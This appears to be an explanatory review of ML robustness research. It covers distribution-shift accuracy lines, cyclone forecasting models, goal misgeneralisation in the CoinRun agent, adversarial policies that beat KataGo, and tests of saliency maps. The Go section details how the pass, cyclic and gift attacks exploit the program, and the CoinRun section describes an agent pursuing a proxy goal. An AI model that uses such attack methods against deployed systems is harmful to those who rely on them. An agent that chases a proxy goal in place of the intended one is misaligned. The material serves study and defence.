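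The line is straight only after a probit transform, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The transform converts each accuracy to the point on the standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. Without the transform, the line would have to bend because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

The table shows how well a straight line fits the transformed scores. An R² of 1 means the old score determines the new one exactly, and 0 means the old score doesn't help predict the new one.

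| Old data | New data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | A fresh set, collected in much the same way | 0.997 |
| ImageNet photographs | A fresh set, collected in much the same way | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | Photographs from other cameras, models first trained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs | Photographs from other cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |
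| CIFAR-10 photographs | The same photographs with random noise in every pixel | 0.44 |

For a given pair of distributions, models that differed in size, length of training or amount of old data usually stayed on the same line relating accuracy on the old data to accuracy on the new. Accuracy on the new data could be much lower, but the drop could usually be predicted from accuracy on the old data.

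A simple model explains how this can happen. Suppose that a case has a label y of 1 or −1, and that its d features are normally distributed around y·μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ adds up the weighted features and returns the sign of the total. The total has mean y(θ·μ) and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. The classifier is therefore right with a probability whose probit is

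a = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖).

Now let the distribution shift, so that μ becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and σ becomes γσ. Putting these into the same formula gives the new probit:

a′ = (α/γ)·a + (β/γσ)·(θ·Δ / ‖θ‖).

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. The second term depends on the classifier, but it shrinks in proportion to 1/√d because two unrelated directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly at right angles. With a slope of 0.7, a classifier with 90% accuracy on the old data will have about 81.5% on the new data, and one with 99% will have about 94.8%.

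The derivation also implies that the line should fail when Δ is related to θ. Somebody who knows the model can create such a relation by deliberately choosing the worst direction, as attackers of Go programs have in effect done. A shift that breaks a shortcut causes a similar problem because it removes the very feature that some models rely on and others do not. The derivation also requires the noise to keep its shape. Miller and colleagues tested this by replacing the uniform noise in the last row of the table with noise that had the same pattern of correlations as the photographs, and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

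The most worrying exception is Camelyon17, a set of tissue images used to test whether models can detect tumours. The images come from several hospitals, which stain and scan their slides differently. Among models that were about 95% accurate on images from hospitals in the training data, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Training on artificially varied images greatly reduced it but did not eliminate it.

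The linear trend is compatible with the seed experiments. On a plot of this kind, the 50 copies of ResNet-50 would form a thin vertical column. If their scores follow a bell curve, the column would be about one point tall for ObjectNet and about ten points tall for pixelated images. A line drawn through models that range from poor to excellent could pass through either column, but it would predict a copy's score well on ObjectNet and only roughly on pixelated images.

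The line is useful in fewer situations than its R² suggests, because drawing it requires labelled data from the new hospital or year and the scores of several models on that data. The operator of a new model can then use the line to predict the model's score there from its held-out score. An operator moving an existing model to a hospital where no models have been scored has no such line, and cannot tell in advance whether the move will resemble the satellite images or Camelyon17.

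### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Extrapolation might be easier in physical systems, since the same laws govern weak and strong storms. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested this with FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts the state of the whole atmosphere in steps of a few hours. Here it learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, using the years 1979 to 2015.

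They prepared five versions of the training data. The first was complete. The second left out every moment at which the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which removed roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual scale. Because this deleted a quarter of the data, they made a third version as a control, deleting a quarter at random but keeping the strong storms. The fourth lacked strong storms only in the western Pacific, and the fifth only in the North Atlantic. They trained five networks on each version and tested them on the 20 Category 5 cyclones of 2018 to 2023.

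The networks trained without strong storms did about as well as the others on ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of strong cyclones, but they failed to predict how intense the strong ones would become. Hurricane Lee, in 2023, intensified within a day from a moderate storm to an extreme one. Nearly all of the 255 forecasts from networks trained on the complete data predicted that its pressure would fall below 970 hectopascals, the mark of a Category 5 storm, though about a day late. The forecasts from the networks trained without strong storms first showed Lee weakening, and never showed its pressure below 980. When Sun and colleagues started these networks from a storm already stronger than any in their training data, the forecasts weakened it towards the range they had been trained on. The control networks did well, so the failure was not caused by a shortage of data.

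The networks that lacked strong storms in only one ocean basin did much better there. They forecast that every tested storm in the basin would intensify, and predicted pressures well below 970 hectopascals for many of them. For three of the 13 storms in the western Pacific, the networks without strong Pacific storms matched those with complete data. This transfer between basins surprised Sun and colleagues, because the inputs implicitly reveal the region. All the training sets also included deep low-pressure systems from outside the tropics, but these did not help with tropical cyclones, which draw their energy from a different process. The networks could apply what they had learned about one kind of storm to the same kind in a new place, but could not extend what they had learned from weak storms to strong ones.

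The experiment covers one network, and Sun and colleagues only conjecture that others would behave the same way. Later models forecast actual cyclones better. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared newer systems, which produce many possible forecasts instead of one, with the physics-based forecasts of the European weather centre ECMWF. The best of the newer systems, FGN, forecast storm positions better for about 90% of the 41 qualifying storms from 2025. It still underestimated the strongest winds, while the physics-based forecasts stayed within 10% of the reference. The newer systems had strong storms in their training data, so the comparison does not repeat the test of extrapolation.

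The direction of an error may be predictable even when its size is not. ERA5 understates the highest winds in cyclones. The models FGN and GenCast had further training on data with stronger winds, but the intensities they forecast stayed close to those in ERA5. A forecaster who knows that a model was trained on ERA5 therefore has good reason to expect it to underestimate cyclone winds.

### The coin at the end of the level

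Networks that act rather than predict can fail in a different way. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, and training makes the actions that lead to reward more likely. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward only when it touches a coin. The levels varied endlessly, but in training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

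The experimenters then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still ran and jumped competently, but it generally went past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent's skills carry over to the new setting but its behaviour serves something other than the reward. They define it formally by comparing two explanations of a sequence of actions, one that attributes it to an agent pursuing some reward and one that attributes it to a mechanism pursuing none. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the true reward is low but the first explanation fits better. The definition describes behaviour without implying intentions, and it is computable only in very simple worlds.

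This is another case of underspecification, because going right and going to the coin earned the same reward on every training level. An ordinary score might also hide the problem by making the agent look partly successful. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the coin on 59% of the altered levels, but a baseline agent collected it on 55.5% because the coin is often on the way.

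More varied training helped a lot. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it far more often, and higher percentages helped further. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find coins everywhere. How much variety is needed depends on the task. Langosco and colleagues also trained a mouse to reach a piece of cheese in a maze, at first always placing the cheese in the top right corner. They gradually enlarged the region where it could appear during training, but the mouse kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large.

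To vary the training, a developer must notice which two things always go together, and even then may not guess which of them the agent will follow. In a second maze, the reward was a yellow line, and the test offered a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape, but no one could have predicted that from the task. In CoinRun, the agent might have learned to go right or to go to the wall. Langosco and colleagues could tell which only by making the wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got that far. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest value just in front of the wall, so two parts of the same network had generalised differently from the same experience.

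*CoinRun* reports that an algorithm called ACE solved the problem by continuing to learn on the altered levels without reward. This would help when a developer can collect examples of the new situation before the agent has to act in it.

### Averages and individual cases

An engineer who has measured several models under a particular kind of shift can often predict the next model's average score to within a point or two. Predicting which cases that model will get wrong is much harder. On ObjectNet, the copies of ResNet-50 had nearly identical accuracies, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, but any two copies gave different answers for 51% of the images on average, compared with 16% for ordinary photographs. Some of that disagreement is between two wrong answers, since the copies were wrong about three times in four. But disagreement also rose for BiT, from 6% to 25%, and BiT was right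 about half the time.

D'Amour and colleagues compared two versions of the kidney model that differed only in the seed. They altered the time of day and the blood tests in the data and counted the decisions that changed. Most of the changed decisions concerned different patients or different moments in the two versions. If a hospital retrained its model with a new seed, the model could perform just as well overall but miss warnings for different patients.

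Scores for a group are more informative than an overall average, but they have the same weakness on a smaller scale. Chalumeau and colleagues found that GenCast and FourCastNet 3, a successor to the network in the cyclone experiment, differed by only about 1% on a global measure of error. Near cyclones, GenCast's error was 3 to 5% lower, yet FourCastNet 3 predicted peak winds more accurately for roughly the first six days of a forecast. Someone choosing between them for evacuation planning would first have to decide whether the storm's position or its strength matters more, and then compare the models on that measure.

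Training several copies of a model and checking where they disagree is a practical way to find doubtful cases. D'Amour and colleagues note that such groups of models are good at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and a hospital could send the disputed cases to a doctor. The method depends on the copies failing differently. Every forecast of Hurricane Lee from the five networks trained without strong storms showed the hurricane weakening at first. The networks started from different random weights, but their training data had the same gap, so their agreement was no evidence that the forecast was right.

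## Go programs: a weakness found and three attempts to remove it

An opponent in a game can search for a model's worst case, which nobody did in the experiments described so far. Go gives a narrow learned system nearly every advantage in withstanding such a search, because the rules are fixed, there is one task, and a player can only place a stone or pass. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) points to two more advantages. The best programs play far better than any human, and since every game has a winner and a loser, learning to withstand hostile opponents need not conflict with learning to play well. According to the explainer *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, people agreed that human dominance was over in March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one.

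### How KataGo chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of the same colour connected along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by occupying its last liberty. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, was the strongest Go program open to the public when researchers attacked it. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The program then explores possible continuations one position at a time, and each step of this search is a visit. To decide where to look next, it follows the move c with the highest value of

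V(c) + α · P(c) · √N / (1 + n(c)).

Here V(c) is the average estimate over the positions already examined after move c, P(c) is the network's probability for c, N is the number of visits so far, n(c) is the number spent on c, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that look good, and the second favours moves the search has rarely visited. KataGo usually plays the move with the most visits.

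KataGo learns by playing against itself. Training adjusts the weights to bring the network's probabilities closer to the moves the search chose, and its estimates closer to the actual results. More visits make the program stronger. Tseng and colleagues estimate that a version from December 2023 surpasses the best humans with only 64 visits per move.

### The pass attack and the cyclic attack

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary started with random weights and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's replies, but it could not read the weights. An adversary that always loses learns slowly, so the researchers first trained it against early versions of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, they moved it on to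 stronger versions, and then to versions that used more search.

The adversary's first successful strategy exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass in succession. It secured one corner and left some stones in the area that KataGo had surrounded. Human players would agree that those stones were dead and remove them before counting. But the researchers used the computer rules KataGo had trained on, and under those rules the stray stones kept KataGo from scoring the area. KataGo passed anyway, and the adversary then passed and won on the count. This pass attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much compute as training KataGo.

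Wang and colleagues fixed the fault by adding a hand-written rule that lets KataGo pass only when it has no legal moves left outside territory that is already permanently safe. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games. The patched program won 461 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one at 2,048 visits, so the patch weakened KataGo only slightly. The rule fully corrected the fault because it restricts passing in every position.

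A new adversary, which the researchers trained against the patched program, found a different weakness and exploited it with a cyclic attack. The adversary leaves a small group of stones in an area that KataGo controls. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join up into a closed ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties one by one. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late and loses the whole ring. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

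The cyclic adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which can take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. Wang and colleagues estimated that training the adversary took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues later revised this to 10%. The adversary loses to human amateurs.

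The search formula suggests why extra visits help only slowly. The network guides the search, so its errors can keep the search from trying the moves that would reveal them. Suppose α is 1 and the network gives the move that would save the ring a probability of 0.001. If the search has not yet tried that move, its bonus is 0.001 × √4,096, or 0.064, after 4,096 visits, and 0.256 after 65,536. The search tries the move only when this bonus outweighs the apparent advantage of the other moves. Even then, the network has to judge the resulting positions correctly.

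Other programs have the same weakness. The adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without any training against them. These rates are low, but the adversary loses to amateurs and should win practically no games against programs this strong. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, with no computer assistance. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other people have used the attack to beat several more programs, including FineArt and Sai.

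### Three defences

Tseng and colleagues tried three ways of removing the weakness and tested each by training a new adversary against the defended program. The table shows the main results from the longer version of their paper, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). The third column compares the compute used to train the adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, with the compute used to train the program it attacked.

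| Program attacked | Attack | Adversary's training cost | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | 10% | 97% at 4,096 visits, 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 91% at 512 visits |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retuned cyclic | 13% | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retuned cyclic, larger ring | 9% | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 |
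| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | Last adversary of the nine rounds | 26% | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | Separately trained cyclic | 5% | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | Retuned cyclic | 467% | 78% at 65,536 visits |

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-made positions where a cyclic attack was already under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. The original attack soon stopped working. According to the research team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the network of May 2023 beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games even without search. But Tseng and colleagues report that training the old adversary further against the defended program raised its win rate from 0% to 92%, with 8% of the computing used for the defence.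 The retrained adversary used only a slight variation on its earlier strategy.

They also found an attack that does not involve a ring. In this "gift attack", KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to capture one back. The rules forbid that recapture because it would repeat an earlier position of the whole board, so a group the adversary would otherwise have lost survives. The mistake is surprising because KataGo trained under this rule and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves. More search largely prevents the mistake, and the attack's win rate falls sharply above about 1,000 visits.

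In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and the newest cyclic attack to the training data. By May, the gift attack, which had won 91% of games at 512 visits, won none of 200, and the cyclic attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then retuned an older cyclic adversary against the May network. This took 293 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor, here a V100), less than 1% of the compute used to train the network. It produced the attack with a larger ring, which won most games even at 65,536 visits.

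Hand-made positions cover only the attacks that people have already noticed, so Tseng and colleagues automated the process of finding attacks and training against them. In each round, they trained KataGo until its win rate against the latest adversary levelled off, with 18% of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself. They then retrained the adversary against the improved program. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the adversaries it had trained against. It was still far above human level at ordinary Go but had become somewhat weaker, losing 66% of games to the undefended 2022 network at equal search.

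The adversary from the ninth round, which KataGo had not yet trained against, won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. The researchers also tested the defence by training an adversary that never played the intermediate versions. It won 81% of games at 512 visits by leaving many of its own stones open to immediate capture. KataGo could have saved its ring by capturing one of them, but did not. This attack almost stopped working when KataGo searched more.

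A human who can defend against one of these attacks can defend against nearly all of them, because the same defence works whatever the ring's shape or position, but KataGo had to learn each variation more or less separately. Tseng and colleagues call a program human-robust if no ordinarily skilled person could take over some of its moves and reliably turn a loss into a win. None of the defended programs met that standard, because an amateur could almost always avoid the decisive blunders.

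**A different kind of network.** Tseng and colleagues used self-play to train a vision transformer from scratch. KataGo's convolutional network combines the information at each point with information from nearby points in each layer, while a vision transformer divides the board into small patches and can relate any patch directly to any other. The transformer won two of three games against professionals. The original cyclic adversary, which had never played this program, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits, and a retuned version won 78% at 65,536. The adversary's training compute looks large in the table because the transformer itself was trained only briefly. Pelrine also beat the transformer without computer assistance, and found it the easiest of the defended programs to attack.

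### What causes the weakness

Wu offered an explanation in the discussion below *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. A convolutional network passes information between neighbouring points, so it can count a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone, with each stone adding its own. In a line of twelve stones with three liberties, the total reaches three at the far end and stops. If the same twelve stones form a ring, the total can go round again and grow to six, then nine, because there is no far end. A ring that is about to die therefore appears safe to the network.

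A correct method is harder to learn because it would have to track which liberties it had already counted. Wu estimated that large rings of this kind arise in fewer than 0.1% of games, so the simpler method almost always works and training does little to replace it. He was more than 70% confident that this explanation was broadly right. The problem resembles underspecification, because the two methods give the same count in almost all training games. Another comment in the discussion compares the fault to a common programming bug, in which a program explores a network of connected points without recording which ones it has visited. In ordinary software, a programmer could fix this by adding the missing record.

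Several observations support the claim that the ring itself triggers the error. Wu found that editing a position to break the ring removes the misjudgement, even if the small group inside remains surrounded. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* includes a similar test of the vision transformer on an 11-by-11 board. In a position that Black was winning, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning at 512 visits. Swapping one stone broke the ring, and the estimate fell to 1.7%. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a ring and one without. A few channels in layer 26 responded very differently, while the layer before showed little difference. Training on cyclic positions changed the same channels in a similar way. This shows where in the network the error appears, but not what the network computes there, so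 it doesn't confirm that KataGo counts liberties twice.

The transformer's failure weakens the part of Wu's explanation that depends on convolution, since a transformer need not pass information from neighbour to neighbour. Wu had said beforehand that he did not know whether a transformer would do better. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause, although they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem. They suspect self-play. A program that plays only against itself always meets an opponent with the same blind spot, so neither side learns to build a trap that the other would fall into. In theory, an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's training evidently did not produce one.

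Self-play may be why the training games contained so few rings, so self-play and the rarity of rings are compatible explanations. But neither fully explains why KataGo remained vulnerable after its developers had added many rings to the training data. They also don't clearly explain the gift attack, which has no ring. A comment on *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of the later experiments, suggests that the gift attack may just delay the damage until it is too far ahead for the network to predict.

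The diagnosis is therefore good enough to predict that KataGo may misjudge a large ring, and even to teach a person to exploit the error, but not to predict which rings KataGo will still misjudge after the next round of training. Tseng and colleagues tested no network later than May 2024. KataGo began releasing larger networks that month, but the researchers would have had to change their software to attack them, so these experiments do not show whether the larger networks have the same weakness.

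Adding positions to the training data has fixed a different fault. Early versions of KataGo mishandled the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult opening sequence in the corner, and its developers corrected this by starting some training games from that sequence. The vision transformer was trained without those positions and lost a game to the professional Ryan Li after he played the same opening. The method may have worked so much better on the Flying Dagger than on rings because the Flying Dagger is one fairly specific sequence, whereas an attacker can build a ring in many sizes, shapes and places.

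### The case for the defences

The defences made attacks harder. The adversary trained separately against the nine-round program levelled off at a 4% win rate at 4,096 visits, whereas the original adversary had gone on to beat the undefended network at that level of search. One of the attacks on the December 2023 network always built nearly the same shape inside the ring, which suggests that training had blocked many alternatives. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to reproduce that attack by hand at 512 visits, but he beat the same network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt at copying the attack with the larger ring.

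Defending against a known attack also takes much less compute than finding a new one. Over the nine rounds, training the defender took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114. If researchers could find new attacks with less compute, Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection might make a Go program fully robust. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or letting the program keep learning while an attacker probes it. Their experiments tried neither, and every adversary attacked a program whose weights stayed fixed.

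An attack may fail only because the adversary's training got stuck, so it is hard to tell whether a defense has worked. The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did badly, which made the versions of KataGo they targeted look robust, but the ninth adversary beat all of those versions. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it abruptly found a strategy that worked against heavy search, so stopping the experiment early would have made KataGo look safe.

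The cyclic and gift attacks succeeded only on boards of at least 11 by 11. Wu considers the game on an 8-by-8 board tentatively solved, meaning that KataGo has found most of the best opening lines. A program that plays almost perfectly leaves an attacker little to exploit, but few practical tasks are small enough for a program to perform them that well.

Ordinary opponents rarely trigger the weakness. Enthusiasts and professionals used KataGo for about three years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited it before they did. Even a very large sample of normal games would have given an accurate and reassuring estimate of how often KataGo loses. That estimate is still relevant for someone who uses the program to review their own games, but it is much less useful to anyone running KataGo on a public server, where a strong amateur who has read about the attack can set up the rare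 position on purpose.

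## Experiments on finding the cause of a failure

Researchers know that KataGo tends to misjudge large rings, but they don't know exactly what its network computes when it does. Some learned models are much easier to diagnose because a person can see the fault on a graph.

### A pneumonia model that people could read

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. But another method, which learned readable rules, found that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate below the average. A program that used this pattern to decide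 whom to admit would have sent patients with asthma home, without the care that had lowered their death rate.

A held-out test could not reveal this fault, because the held-out patients had received the same care, so a model scored better by rating asthma as protective. The project's researchers assumed the neural networks had learned the pattern too, and they knew several ways to remove it, such as deleting the asthma feature. They rejected the networks anyway because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received intensive treatment, which could have led a network to rate pregnancy as protective.

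Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the data with a model of the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here E[y] is the predicted probability p of death, and g converts it to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The constant β₀ sets the average risk. Each fⱼ is a learned curve giving the points that one feature adds to or subtracts from the score, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features. Lou, Caruana and colleagues had added the pairs in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (2013) because models with only single-feature curves were significantly less accurate than models that let features interact. The pneumonia model has 46 features and uses 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so a doctor can inspect the whole model as 56 graphs. A patient with a score of −2.2 has a 10% risk of death. A fever above 41.5°C adds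 about one point, which raises that patient's risk to 23%.

The asthma graph showed a lower risk for patients with asthma. Caruana and colleagues could correct this by setting the term to zero or by redrawing the graph so that asthma raised the risk. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also showed a lower risk, probably for the same reason, and nobody in the original project had noticed either. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later conference abstract, suggests that the 1990s neural network had also learned the chest pain pattern. The rule-based method had learned no rule about chest pain, so nothing had alerted the researchers.

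The readable model was also slightly more accurate than the other models tested. AUC, a common measure of accuracy for such models, is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing scores 0.5. The readable model scored 0.858, two opaque models built from many decision trees scored 0.849 and 0.846, and logistic regression scored 0.843.

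But a readable graph may still be hard to explain. The risk from age jumps at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump and that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently, but either jump could also be an artifact of the data. The graphs also depend on one another. If an engineer deletes a feature and retrains the model, the graphs for related features can change, so deleting asthma might move part of its effect to wheezing. Setting the asthma term to zero after training avoids this because the other terms stay the same.

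### How saliency maps work

A classifier for photographs has no such graphs. Engineers often use a saliency map instead, which colours each pixel of an image by its importance to the network's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient. If S(x) is the network's score for a class, such as "bird", for image x, the map shows ∂S/∂x, which is how fast the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. For a linear model with the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂).

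The gradient can be zero for a pixel that matters. Suppose the score depends on one pixel of brightness x and equals 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The score rises with x until it reaches 1 and then stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though turning the pixel black (x = 0) would lower the score from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients avoids this problem by brightening the pixel gradually from black to its actual value, averaging the gradient along the way, and multiplying by the total change in brightness. The gradient is 1 for the first half of this path and 0 for the second half, so the result is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the amount the pixel added to the score.

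Other methods are meant to make the map cleaner. SmoothGrad averages the maps for many noisy copies of an image. Guided backpropagation calculates the gradient as usual, working backwards through the network, but discards negative values at each ReLU. Its maps are sharp and often trace the outline of the object.

A sharp map can be misleading, however. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output, and made new maps at each step. The network could no longer recognise a bird, yet the maps from guided backpropagation did not change, whereas gradient maps did, as they should. With integrated gradients, the shape of the bird remained visible after several parts of the network had been randomised, but the map's positive and negative values soon bore no relation to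 the original ones.

The same team also trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise each image's label. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, as though its shape had mattered. An edge detector, which traces outlines without using any network, produced pictures much like some of the maps. An engineer who judged a map by whether it picked out the bird could therefore mistake a tracing of the image's outlines for an explanation of the model.

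*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that these results depend partly on the task. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps differed from those of a random network. A method can therefore fail the original test and still be useful on some images. Passing the test is also weak evidence that a method can diagnose errors, since a map can respond to a network's weights without showing what caused an error.

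### Planting a fault and looking for it

One direct way to test a diagnostic method is to create a fault deliberately and check whether the method finds it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network then classified empty skies and forests with 97% accuracy, which showed that it had learned the backgrounds. Most of the saliency methods correctly highlighted the background, but their scores depended on which version of the ideal map they were compared with. One method scored 0.98 out of 1 for similarity to one version and 0.075 for similarity to another.

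The maps were much less useful for finding mislabelled training examples. The researchers flipped 10% of the labels and compared the map for each mislabelled image with the map for the same image from a network trained on the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so the maps gave little sign that anything was wrong.

Finding the shortcut is harder when nobody knows what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, after adding a hospital tag to every image of a child who had not reached puberty. Other versions used a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if adding it to other images changed the answer to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time. This happened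 less than 10% of the time in the normal networks they trained for comparison.

When an image contained the tag, the maps highlighted it, often even when the network ignored it. The table gives the average similarity between each method's maps and an ideal map that highlights only the tag. It includes a second task, identifying dog breeds, in which the researchers planted a tag the same way.

| Method | Bone age, network relies on tag | Bone age, network ignores tag | Dog breed, network relies on tag | Dog breed, network ignores tag |
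|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For dog breeds, the gradient maps matched the ideal slightly better when the network ignored the tag. An engineer who saw a bright tag on one of these maps would have learned almost nothing about whether the network used the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed a blurred background.

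The study also tested two kinds of explanation besides the maps. With TCAV, a user supplies examples of a concept, such as hospital tags, and the method measures how much the network's output depends on it. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, with fewer false alarms than the maps, but it missed the blur. The second kind of explanation ranks the training examples by their influence on a prediction. When a test image contained the shortcut, more of the top-ranked examples contained it too, and this worked even for blur. But to find the shortcut this way, an engineer has to pick a test image that contains it and then notice what the top examples have in common.

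The evidence is less clear when the engineer has only images without the shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods could not reliably reveal an unknown shortcut. Yet for bone age, three of the four methods produced maps of ordinary images that differed considerably between the faulty and normal networks, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39. The maps therefore contained a trace of the fault, but an engineer rarely has a normal version of the network for comparison, and a difference between two maps does not identify the tag. Contrary to Adebayo and colleagues, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts. In another experiment with a planted shortcut, *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) found that a smoothed and squared version of integrated gradients reflected the network's behaviour better than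 the plain version.

### What people do with explanations

An accurate explanation is useful only if people draw the right conclusion from it. In the 2020 experiments, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling software that identified animals. They saw photographs of dogs, the software's answers and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the software. The median rating for the network that relied on backgrounds was 2 or 3, depending on the type of map, compared with 3 or 4 for a normal network. Most participants noticed that the maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some recommended the network anyway. They rejected other faulty networks more firmly, mainly because they could see that the answers were wrong. Judging software by its answers might not work for X-rays, because a layperson can't recognise a wrong diagnosis.

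The 2022 study repeated the exercise with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. The researchers warned only some of them that the network might rely on a shortcut. Participants they did not warn gave the faulty network a median rating of 3 with each type of explanation and 4 without one, so the explanations made them more doubtful but did not lead them to reject it. Among those they warned, only the TCAV group rejected the faulty network, with a median of 2. That group also doubted the normal network, rating it 3.

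An explanation may also apply to only one copy of a model. Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, trained 1,000 networks on each of five sets of financial records, changing only the random starting weights. Networks with nearly equal accuracy often gave different explanations for the same case. If a bank told an applicant which factors had counted against a loan, retraining the network from different starting weights could change the list. Averaging several networks made the explanations more consistent, but networks trained on the same data can agree and still be wrong, as with the forecasts of Hurricane Lee.

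### Chest X-rays from different hospitals

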